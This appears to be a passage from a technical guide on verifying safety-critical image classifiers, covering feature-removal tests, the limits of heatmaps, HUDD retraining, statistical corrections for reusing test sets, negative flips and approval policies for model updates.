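The heatmap check would not find this fault. A vest is on the pedestrian, so the heatmap's peak and most of the attribution lie inside the pedestrian's outline in every correct detection. A segment attribution table would rank "torso" first, which seems reasonable for a pedestrian detector. An expert would probably approve the heatmaps too, because they show that the chest matters but not whether its shape, colour or reflectivity does. Testing by weather and time of day would not help if the staff wore vests in every condition.

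### Removing or adding the suspected feature

In the last step of the heatmap check, which is the stronger test, the team changes the suspected feature and measures the model's response. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) calculates the fall in the score, as occlusion does, but removes a whole feature instead of covering a patch. Removing a vest might lower the pedestrian score from 8 to 3 without changing the model's decision, so the team should record changes in both the score and the decision.

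For the invented detector, the team could run four versions of the test:

| Change to the images | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Make the vest look like an ordinary jacket (200 people) | 196 | 80 |
| Recolour an equal area of the trousers (the same 200 people) | 196 | 194 |
| Add a vest to someone without one (200 people) | 80 | 190 |
| Hang a vest on a traffic bollard (100 bollards) | 0 | 30 |

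The first row shows that the detector often needs the vest. The second, a control, shows that editing the image is not enough to cause the misses. The third shows that adding a vest makes the detector find many people it would otherwise miss, and the fourth shows that a vest alone can cause a false alarm. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a test similar to the last one when they added a source tag to a photograph of a Ferrari.

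This test can also support a claim that a feature has little effect. If the detector finds 59 independent pedestrians wearing vests and still finds all of them after the vests are removed, the zero-failure rule lets the team claim with 95% confidence that removing a vest makes the detector miss at most 5% of the pedestrians it would otherwise find. The claim applies to people and vests like those in the test.

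The edit has to change the suspected feature and as little else as possible. A grey rectangle over the vest would also hide the chest, and a badly blended edit could itself affect the model's output. Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the feature is still visible, other parts have changed noticeably or the edit has left obvious marks. In a vehicle test, the company can avoid most of these problems by filming the same person twice, with and without the vest.

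Like occlusion, this test can miss a feature when another feature can substitute for it. The team should therefore remove similar features, such as a vest and reflective stripes on the trousers, separately and then together.

Wang and Lu also replaced the part of the network's internal representation at the feature's position with the same part from the edited image, at each layer. In an early layer, this reversed most of the feature's effect on the score. In later layers it often reversed little, because the feature's influence no longer depended mainly on that position. This is a reason for caution with Grad-CAM, which marks regions of the image based on where signals appear in a late layer. By that layer, a feature in one corner may influence the score through signals elsewhere.

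Some methods search for features to change, so the team doesn't have to suspect one first. In the method that did best in Delzer and Bender's study, a generative model makes small changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. For example, a smile classifier should change its answer when the generator makes a face smile, but if it does so when only a watermark gets bolder, it is relying on a shortcut.

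The method takes the images that exposed a shortcut and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. When both classes were biased, this raised average accuracy from 51% to 80% on the smiling faces and from 51% to 95% on the squares. On the tissue images with one class biased, accuracy stayed at 75%. The study used a model trained on balanced data in place of the expert, so the results assume an expert who is not misled by the shortcut.

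### The dispute over heatmaps as safety evidence

Researchers disagree about what heatmaps can contribute to a safety argument. The most widely shared view is that they help find faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that accuracy measures cannot distinguish a sound strategy from a shortcut, so developers also need to examine how a model reaches its answers. Developers can also use heatmaps to choose new training data, as in HUDD, a method that groups a model's errors by their heatmaps.

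Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept this use in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, but reject heatmaps as reassurance about individual decisions. A heatmap shows a region, and the viewer has to guess what the model found there. People tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for, as they might with the reflective vest. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external testing instead. But DeGrave and colleagues' results show that an external test can miss a shortcut that is also present at the new hospital.

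Others would accept explanations as supporting evidence. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues build part of a safety argument for a system that helps decide when to take patients off a ventilator. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. Their example is not an image classifier, and the planted-shortcut experiments suggest that a clean heatmap may be weak support.

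Rudin (2019) takes the strictest position in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. She argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a complex model without being as complex as the model itself. She also shows that heatmaps of the same image can look almost identical for two very different classes. She recommends instead using models whose reasoning people can follow directly.

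Salay and Czarnecki also regard the lack of interpretability as an obstacle to safety assurance. They propose combining neural networks with a slower reasoning process based on explicit questions, such as whether an object has wheels. This would make part of the decision easier to inspect, but neural networks would still answer the questions about the image, and each network could use a shortcut. Much of the design also remains to be built.

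Much of the disagreement comes from treating a heatmap that reveals nothing as evidence just as strong as one that reveals a fault. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of relying on a shortcut, and the heatmap check detects 60% of shortcuts but raises a false alarm for 20% of sound models (all three figures are invented). The chance of a shortcut rises to 56% if the check finds a problem, but falls only to 18% if it finds nothing.

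A heatmap that suggests a shortcut is therefore a good reason to run a feature-removal test, but not enough to reject the model. Clean heatmaps are far too weak as evidence that the model has no shortcuts. In the safety case, the team can make a narrower claim, such as "removing a reflective vest loses at most 5% of detections", and support it with the removal test. The heatmaps belong in the record of how the team looked for shortcuts, along with the suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

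## Retraining until the model passes

When a classifier falls short of its threshold, developers usually sort its errors by cause, collect or generate images for each cause, retrain the model on them and test it again. Repeating these steps can remove faults, but each new test is also another chance for an inadequate model to pass by luck.

### Sorting errors with HUDD

A person can sort 50 misses by hand, but a large test may produce thousands of errors. HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) sorts the errors and chooses new images automatically. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) developed it with IEE, a supplier of sensors that monitor car drivers, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*.

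HUDD starts with the test images that the network got wrong. For each one, it uses LRP to calculate how much every neuron in the inner layers contributed to the output. It then compares the images in pairs, one layer at a time, after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1:

distance between images a and b = √(sum over all neurons i of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Each image starts as its own group. The software repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. It then chooses the number of groups beyond which adding more would barely make them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups. In the experiments, this took between 40 minutes and 14 hours.

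Engineers then look at about five images from each group. A network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze made 5,371 errors, which HUDD sorted into 16 groups, so engineers would need to view only 80 images. In some groups the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In one group the eyes looked straight ahead, and the network had no class for that direction. Retraining can help with the border cases, but developers need to add a class to fix the last group.

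Most of the images came from simulators, so Fahmy and colleagues could check the groups against the simulator's settings. They counted a group as explained if its images had similar values for a setting they had listed as a likely cause of errors, and those values were in the range where they expected errors. This was true of 13 of the 15 gaze groups (the paper counts 16 elsewhere), 15 of the 17 head-position groups and 8 of the 14 closed-eye groups. Images in the two unexplained head-position groups showed white teeth, which did not appear in the training images. The researchers had not listed teeth as a likely cause, so the grouping can reveal unexpected faults. The study did not test whether engineers who view five images per group identify the right cause.

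### Choosing the new images

The team next gathers a large pool of unlabelled images. HUDD takes a number of them for each group:

new images for a group = test images × s × error rate × the group's share of the errors

Fahmy and colleagues set s to 0.3. The number of test images times the error rate is the number of errors, so the formula reduces to 0.3 times the number of errors in the group. A group of 100 errors gets 30 new images.

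HUDD assigns each image in the pool to the group that contains the most similar error, or to the next closest group if that one is full. Engineers label only the images it selects, 1,615 of 72,500 for the gaze network. The software duplicates images at random until all groups are the same size, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. It then retrains the existing network on these images and the original training set. Keeping the original images is meant to stop the network from getting worse on inputs it already handled.

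For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of randomly chosen images. They retrained one set of networks on all of these and another only on those the old network got wrong. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows accuracy, with the better of the two random methods in each row:

| Network's task | Before | Random selection | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
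| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Glasses or none | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD improved accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but this was only 0.30 to 2.08 points more than random selection. Most of the improvement came from training on more images, regardless of how the team chose them. For traffic signs, random selection improved accuracy by 11.08 points, compared with 11.38 for HUDD.

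The two largest gains, for head position and points on the face, also come from a narrow test. The original training images showed six computer-generated faces, the new images added two more, and the test images showed one other face. The extra faces probably explain much of the gain, and a test on one face is weak evidence of how the networks would do on other people.

All six results have a further weakness, because the same test images were used to find the errors, guide the choice of new images and measure the improvement. Random selection did not use the test errors, so part of HUDD's small lead may reflect a better fit to the test images. A team that uses HUDD should take the errors from internal test data and measure the result on images not used in the selection.

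The same research team later developed SAFE (2022), which groups errors by features from a network trained on general photographs, so it doesn't need access to the inner layers of the model under test. The team also developed SEDE (2022), which uses a simulator to generate images like those in each group and describes the conditions they share. This helps when a failure is too rare to collect on the road, but only if the simulator can reproduce its cause.

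### Twenty attempts at the same test

Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a pedestrian detector, and every version has a true recall of 90%. The team tests each on the same 500 pedestrians and accepts any version that finds at least 92% of them. By the binomial formula, a single version passes by luck about 7.5% of the time. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is:

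1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁰ ≈ 79%

The team would then report a recall of at least 92% for a detector whose recall is 90%. A 95% confidence bound does not prevent this, because twenty independent attempts can raise an inadequate model's chance of passing from 5% to 64%.

In practice, the versions share training images and code, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this for 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.6.

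The next table covers the twenty detectors at different levels of correlation. It uses a bell-curve approximation and assumes that every pair of versions is equally correlated.

| Correlation between versions | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 7.5% |

Correlation reduces the risk considerably, but at a correlation of 0.6 the risk is still five times that of a single test. Correlation also makes repeated passes less convincing, because if the 500 images happen to be easy for one version, they are probably easy for the next.

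These figures assume that the developers learn nothing from the results. If they see the scores, they can keep every change that raises them, including changes that suit only these 500 images. In an extreme case, they could make many random variants, keep those that scored slightly above average and combine them by majority vote. The combined model would score well on the test images but no better than before on other images.

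According to Mania and colleagues, the error in the measured accuracy of k models on n images is on the order of √(log k / n) if the developers choose the models without seeing results. A strategy like the majority vote can raise it to √(k / n). Going from 20 models to 80 increases √(log k / n) by about 21% and doubles √(k / n).

### Fresh data, hidden scores and stricter tests

The simplest remedy is to avoid using the verification data while developing and retraining the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. This becomes difficult when the version the developers finally submit fails verification.

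The assessor can collect fresh data for every attempt, but the fleet of 100 aircraft described earlier would need over a year to collect twenty sets of 15,000 approaches to No Entry signs. Fresh data would stop developers from fitting the model to the test, but an inadequate model would still have twenty chances to pass by luck.

A cheaper method is to tell the developers only whether the model passed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this and automatically tests every new version of a model. The system also warns the team when they have used a test set too often. The team can then give the old set to the developers as internal test data, which recovers some of its cost. Because the developers cannot see which images failed, they have to find the causes on their own data and cannot run HUDD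 on the verification images.

Even a pass or a fail reveals something, so the test must become stricter as the number of attempts grows. The basic formula in ease.ml/ci is a one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai also used:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, the amount by which the measured accuracy may exceed the true accuracy, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, n is about 3,750. For several tests, the system divides δ by the number of models that the developers could end up testing:

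| Tests | δ for each test | Independent images needed | Misses allowed in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.05 | 3,750 | 38 |
| Twenty, all versions fixed in advance | 0.05 / 20 | 7,500 | 31 |
| Twenty, each version chosen after seeing earlier results | 0.05 / 2²⁰ | 21,000 | 17 |
| Twenty, with fresh images for each | 0.05 / 20 | 150,000 in total | 31 in each set |

The third row uses 2²⁰ because twenty pass-or-fail results can form about a million different sequences. The developers might respond to each sequence with a different model, and the test has to allow for all of them. The number of images grows only to 21,000 because the formula uses the logarithm of δ.

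The last column is calculated separately, using the exact binomial bound, for a detector that must have a recall of at least 90%. With one test, the detector passes if it finds at least 462 of the 500 pedestrians. With twenty tests and feedback after each, it has to find at least 483. A detector with a true recall of 94% is adequate but would almost never find that many. Near a recall of 90%, the binomial bound would also require far fewer images, about 600, 1,700 and 6,100 for the first three rows.

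*Stopping at the first pass*

A team that wants one acceptable model has no reason to continue after a pass. Renggli and colleagues say that such a team can use the smaller correction of 0.05 / 20, even though the developers learn the result of every test. They are right, because if the test set is still in use, every earlier result must have been a failure. The developers' second model is whatever they would build after one failure, their third is whatever they would build after two, and so on. The correction therefore has to cover only twenty possible models instead of a million, so 7,500 images are enough.

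The argument holds only if the team sets the maximum of twenty attempts beforehand, retires the test set after the first pass or the twentieth failure, and gives developers no scores or failed images. It also covers only one test set. If the team approves ten models over the life of a product, each using a new test set with a 5% chance of passing an inadequate model, and the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one inadequate model could reach 40%.

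*Reducing the labelling*

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Outlining a half-hidden pedestrian takes much longer than two seconds.

To test whether a new model is more accurate than the old one, ease.ml/ci can use fewer labels by skipping images on which both models give the same answer, since these cannot change the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of images, the paper estimates that each new version requires 2,188 labels, with a tolerance of one percentage point and an error probability of 1 in 10,000. This figure excludes the paper's corrections for repeated tests, which for 32 tests raise it to about 2,900 if the versions are fixed in advance and about 6,800 if they are chosen after each result.

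Another method adds random noise to the reported scores, which makes it harder to fit a model to the test images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents such a method as an alternative to collecting fresh data each time. The method generally needs very large test sets to give a useful guarantee.

### A less conservative correction

Dividing the error probability equally among a million possible tests makes it hard for good models to pass. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed less wasteful corrections for repeatedly updated medical software. Their method divides the error probability differently, though developers still learn only whether each update passed. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration.

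The team can assign larger shares to the sequences of results it considers likely. It can also reuse a share after an approval. Suppose the total error probability is 5% and the first update has a share of 1%. If that update passes, its 1% moves to later tests and makes them easier to pass. The 5% limit still holds because it applies to the probability of approving *at least one* bad update. If the first update was good, approving it was not an error, so its share is still available. If it was bad, at least one bad update has already been approved, and later errors don't increase that probability.

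The method can also allow for correlation between the errors of successive updates. If an update makes almost the same errors as one that has just failed, testing it adds little to the chance that a model passes by luck, so the threshold can be less strict than with an equal division. In one version of the method, the developers write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they received no test results. The correction gets smaller as the real updates stay closer to this plan.

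Feng and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, the original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. The simulated developer tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. Without a correction for repeated tests, the procedure approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) appeared to rise by at least 0.02, although it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval to the intended 10%.

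In the second simulation, most of the updates were beneficial:

| Correction | Updates approved, on average |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and correlation between updates | 5 |
| With recycling and a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

The final model had an AUC of about 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal division. The ranking was the same for models that predict dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, but the differences were smaller. None of these experiments used images.

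The largest step in the table, from 2 to 4.5, does not depend on correlation. But recycling requires an earlier approval, so it cannot help a team still trying to get its first model approved. That team can benefit only from unequal shares and the allowance for correlation. The method is therefore more useful for updating an approved product than for retraining a model until it first passes.

### The evidence from ImageNet

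Researchers have tested thousands of models on the same public images, and this reuse seems to have done little damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

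Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images, later models would probably have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to the new images being slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their new images, the models scored almost exactly as well as they had on the original test set.

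*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion from competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see their scores on one test set throughout a competition, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) accepts both findings but describes them as surprising.

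*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches that try many training settings. In about 40% of them, the search moved to settings that looked better in validation but did worse on new data. A single fixed validation set caused more of this overtuning than repeated splits of the data.

The ImageNet results are good evidence that ordinary development does not quickly make a large test set unreliable, but they do not justify reusing a small verification set until a safety classifier passes. The reused ImageNet set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that this is enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, if nobody chooses the models in response to the test results. In a verification set with 500 pedestrians, the measured recall of a single model with 90% recall typically varies by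 1.3 points.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that a test with many classes is harder to exploit, because a wrong answer reveals less about the right one. A classifier that reports "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" has only two classes, so it has less of this protection than an ImageNet classifier, which has 1,000.

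The comparison is weakest for rare errors. ImageNet accuracy is an average over thousands of mistakes, while a safety test may depend on a few pedestrians in fog. Suppose a detector has to find all 59 pedestrians in one condition to show a recall of 95%. A version whose true recall is exactly 95% passes about 5% of the time. If twenty such versions are tested and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The average over all conditions might hardly change, so a study of overall accuracy would not reveal this effect.

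ImageNet researchers mainly want to know which model is better, but a safety engineer needs to know whether a model is good enough. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test set to 72% on a new one, but it still ranked third. With a threshold of 80%, it would have passed the old test and failed the new one. Harder images probably caused the drop, rather than reuse of the old test set, but the drop is still a strong reason to test on fresh data before accepting a model.

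### Passing without improving

A team can also make a model pass without making it better. The most direct way is to add the failed test images to the training set. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 500 pedestrians in a test, and the developers then train it on the images of those 50. If it memorizes 45 of them and still finds the other 450 pedestrians, its measured recall rises from 90% to 99%, although its recall on new images may not have changed.

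Training on neighbouring frames from the same video has a similar effect. Once the developers have used a failed image to decide what data to collect, the assessor should treat the whole set containing that image as internal test data and use a new set for verification.

*Lowering the threshold*

If a detector reaches 91% against a threshold of 92%, the safety engineer should lower the threshold only if a change to the system justifies it. For example, if the engineer adds a second, independent sensor, the camera can miss more objects without increasing the risk. The engineer should calculate the new threshold from that change rather than from the model's score, record the old threshold, the new one and the reason in the safety case, and then run a new test on the model.

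Changing the score cut-off after a failed test also counts as another attempt. Developers who try ten cut-offs on the verification data and report the best have tested ten detectors, even though they trained only one.

*Moving errors out of scope*

Suppose 25 of the 500 pedestrians were more than half hidden, and the detector found 10 of them. After the test, the team decides that such people are outside the operating domain:

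| Pedestrians counted | Found | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 450 | 500 | 90.0% |
| Without the 25 half-hidden people | 440 | 475 | 92.6% |
| Without only the 15 it missed | 450 | 485 | 92.8% |

The last row is plainly wrong because it removes the failures and keeps the successes. The middle row is consistent, but the car is no safer, because half-hidden people will still step into the road. A condition can be excluded from the operating domain only if something keeps the system from operating in it. An operator can keep cars parked in dense fog, but no one can keep a car away from hidden pedestrians, because the car can't detect where they are.

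Some errors come from a faulty definition. In the gaze experiment, eyes looking straight ahead had no correct class, so training could not have fixed the errors on those images. A team may correct such a definition if it applies the change to every image in the test, including those the model got right, and then tests the model on fresh data.

### Deciding when to give up

The team cannot calculate the correction for repeated attempts without limiting their number. If it does not want a limit, it can give each attempt half the error probability of the one before, starting with 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the test soon becomes very hard to pass. By the tenth attempt, the permitted error probability is about 1 in 20,000.

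The assessor also has to know how many attempts the team has made. Reporting "passed at 95% confidence" is misleading if the report leaves out nineteen failed attempts. The team should register each verification test before running it and keep the result whether or not the model passes.

A team may be able to tell before training that an accuracy target is out of reach. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) proposes a feasibility study that estimates the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the available data. This rate can be above zero because an image shows too little to determine its class, fits two classes, or has the wrong label. At long range, for example, a pedestrian and a post may produce almost the same few pixels.

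The tool ease.ml/snoopy compares each image with the most similar labelled images, using features from pretrained networks. A classic result shows that, with unlimited data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. So if copying gives the wrong answer for 10% of images, no classifier could reduce the error rate much below 5%, and a target of 2% is unrealistic with those images.

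With a real data set, the result is only an estimate, and it assumes that the training and validation images come from the same source. It also measures the overall error rate, so a target that looks achievable overall could still be impossible for images of people in fog, and the team should run the test separately for each important condition. A bad result suggests that retraining again on the same kind of images would waste money, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because a sharper camera or a second sensor would provide different data.

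The trend in errors across retraining rounds provides a second warning. Suppose a detector may miss at most 20 of 500 pedestrians in the internal test, and successive rounds reduce its misses from 50 to 38, 33 and 31. The last round removed only two misses, and the team must remove eleven more to meet the limit. If the team had agreed beforehand to stop when a round removes fewer than three, it would stop retraining and consider other sensors, a narrower operating domain or abandoning the project. A difference of two misses could be luck, so a sensible rule would require two poor rounds in a row, each with a different set of new images.

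## Comparing a retrained model with the one it replaces

A retrained model can be more accurate than the old one and still get some images wrong that the old one got right. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of 1,000 test images correctly, and 96% after retraining. Two very different updates could produce this result:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 950 | 920 |
| Old model wrong, new model right | 10 | 40 |
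| Old model right, new model wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Both models wrong | 40 | 10 |

Update B corrects four times as many errors as Update A, but it also adds 30 new ones. New errors can do more harm than old ones because engineers have tuned the tracking software to the old model and users have learned where that model fails.

An image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. The opposite is a positive flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as:

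negative flip rate = images the old model got right and the new model gets wrong / all images

The rate is 0% for Update A and 3% for Update B. The gain in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so neither rate can be calculated from the gain alone.

### The paired test

A paired test uses only the images that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these images is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes/no results, calculates how often chance alone would favour the new model this strongly:

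P = sum, for i from m to d, of C(d, i) / 2ᵈ

Here d is the number of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m is the number of those that the new model gets right. The new model gets 10 out of 10 right for Update A and 40 out of 70 for Update B. If the old and new models were equally accurate, the chance of a result at least this good would be 1 in 1,024 for Update A and about 14% for Update B. The same one-point gain is therefore strong evidence that Update A is an improvement, but weak evidence that Update B is. A tester who treated the 95% and 96% as results from two separate sets of images would get about 14% for both updates.

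Passing this test does not make the new errors acceptable. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, Update B would correct 400 errors and add 300. The probability of a result this good by chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000, but the negative flip rate would still be 3%. The team therefore needs a separate limit on negative flips. If a test on 1,000 independent images finds no negative flips, the exact binomial upper bound on the true rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. If it finds 30, the bound is about 4%.

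### How common negative flips are

Yan and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet. Two copies of ResNet-152, identical except for their random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences were evenly divided, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images, or 2,600 of the 50,000 in the test set, without changing the accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on 3% of images.

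Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary retraining. A network trained on half the images in each class had an error rate of 28.6%. Training on all the images reduced this to 23.7%, but the new network misclassified some images that the old one had classified correctly, amounting to 4% of the test set. Starting from the old network's weights, as HUDD does, did not prevent such errors either.

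Some flips come from the new training images and others from the random start. A team can separate them by training two copies of the new model from different random starts. A flip that appears in both copies probably has a systematic cause, which the team should look for in the new data.

*Training the new model to keep correct answers*

To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for each image:

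penalty = (α + β × c) × distance between the old and new models' outputs

Here c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With their usual settings, α = 1 and β = 5, the new model is penalized six times as much for departing from a correct old answer as for departing equally far from a wrong one. They call this focal distillation. They tested it by training ResNet-18, a smaller network, a second time on the same images. The old model's error rate was 30.24%.

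| Training method | New model's error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Same penalty on all images (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |

Averaging the outputs of 16 networks, for both the old model and the new one, reduced the flip rate to 1.70% and the error rate to 26%. However, the system then has to run 16 networks on every image, which may be too slow for a car.

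Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the new model is a real improvement. In the experiment with twice as many images, it reduced the flip rate from 4.0% to about 2.9% but raised the error rate from 23.7% to 24.8%. The distilled model made fewer new errors but kept more of the old model's errors. A low flip rate is not a sufficient goal on its own, because a team could reduce it to zero by keeping the old model.

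Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) use a simpler method in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*. They start the new model from the old one's weights, train it on the old and new data, and then take a weighted average of the two models' weights. This reduced flips by up to a factor of three, in most cases without losing the gain in accuracy. They tested text classifiers, so a team would have to check whether the method works as well for images.

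*Adding a class*

Retraining sometimes adds a class. The gaze network in the HUDD study, for example, needed one for eyes looking straight ahead. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2026) that new classes reduce the margins of existing ones. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image of a pedestrian scores 8 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "cyclist", the margin is 3. Adding a "scooter rider" class that scores 7 would reduce the margin to 1, and a small further change could then cause a flip.

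Ricci and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training and remove it afterwards. With a bonus of 1.5, the network must score the old class "pedestrian" more than 1.5 points above the new class "scooter rider" to classify a pedestrian correctly during training. The bonus also makes the new classes too easy, so the network learns them less well. To compensate, they apply focal distillation from both the old model and a second new model trained without the bonus.

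The researchers trained a network on half of the ImageNet classes and then retrained it on all 1,000. The two versions of their method use different measures of the distance between outputs. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because each half of the classes has the same number of test images.

| Method | Negative flip rate | Error, old classes | Error, all classes | Error, new classes |
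|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% | 37.4% |
| Margin-preserving, comparing probabilities | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% | 40.8% |
| Margin-preserving, comparing raw scores | 6.02% | 25.46% | 34.12% | 42.8% |

Comparing probabilities removed a third of the flips without reducing overall accuracy, but the error rate on the new classes rose by about 3.5 percentage points. That makes the method a poor choice if the team retrained the model mainly to recognise those classes. It also requires training an extra model and finding a suitable bonus for each data set.

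*Robustness to altered images*

A model can also lose its resistance to altered images. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven published classifiers built to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to cause an error. They counted a robustness flip when their attack on an image failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of test images had robustness flips.

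They also tried to reduce the flips by further training. These are the results for one pair of models:

| Method | Error, ordinary images | Negative flips | Error, altered images | Robustness flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 12.9% | 3.3% | 40.7% | 6.3% |
| Focal distillation | 6.8% | 1.2% | 66.1% | 26.1% |
| Angioni and colleagues' method | 11.3% | 2.3% | 40.5% | 6.0% |

A team that tested only ordinary images would choose focal distillation, but the model that focal distillation produced failed on two thirds of the altered images. Angioni and colleagues included altered images in the training, which avoided this loss of robustness but hardly reduced robustness flips compared with plain replacement. A team can count flips in the same way on foggy or blurred copies of its test images, although fog and blur are not deliberate attacks.

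### How small losses add up

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can result when each version may be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a stricter rule, under which an update must improve either sensitivity (recall) or specificity and must not lower the other by more than 5 percentage points. (Feng also led the 2022 work on reusing test data.) Performance can still decline under this rule if successive updates alternate between the two measures:

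| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 3 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 4 | 76.25% | 80% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but version 5 is worse than version 1 on both measures. A developer could produce such a series without meaning to, for example by simplifying the model several times.

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies, with 50 runs for each situation. In one situation, every proposed update followed the pattern above. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the final sensitivity, which was nearly the same as the final specificity.

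| Policy | Steady decline | Rise, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | Not reported | 71% |
| Approve no updates | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the original version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with all approved versions (two policies) | 78% | 80% |

Comparing updates only with the latest version allowed a loss of about 7 percentage points in the steady-decline scenario. Comparing them only with the original worked in that scenario but failed in the other, because the original was so poor that later models could get much worse and still beat it. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved before it. At its worst, comparing only with the original led to an average of 6.3 bad approvals within a window of 15 rounds.

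The two policies that compared each update with all approved versions made no bad approvals in either situation. They also limit the total error probability by giving each new test part of a fixed allowance. That part becomes available again once the test is old enough to leave the window. One of the two policies increases the allowance after a clear improvement. All the tests use newly collected data, which avoids reusing a test set.

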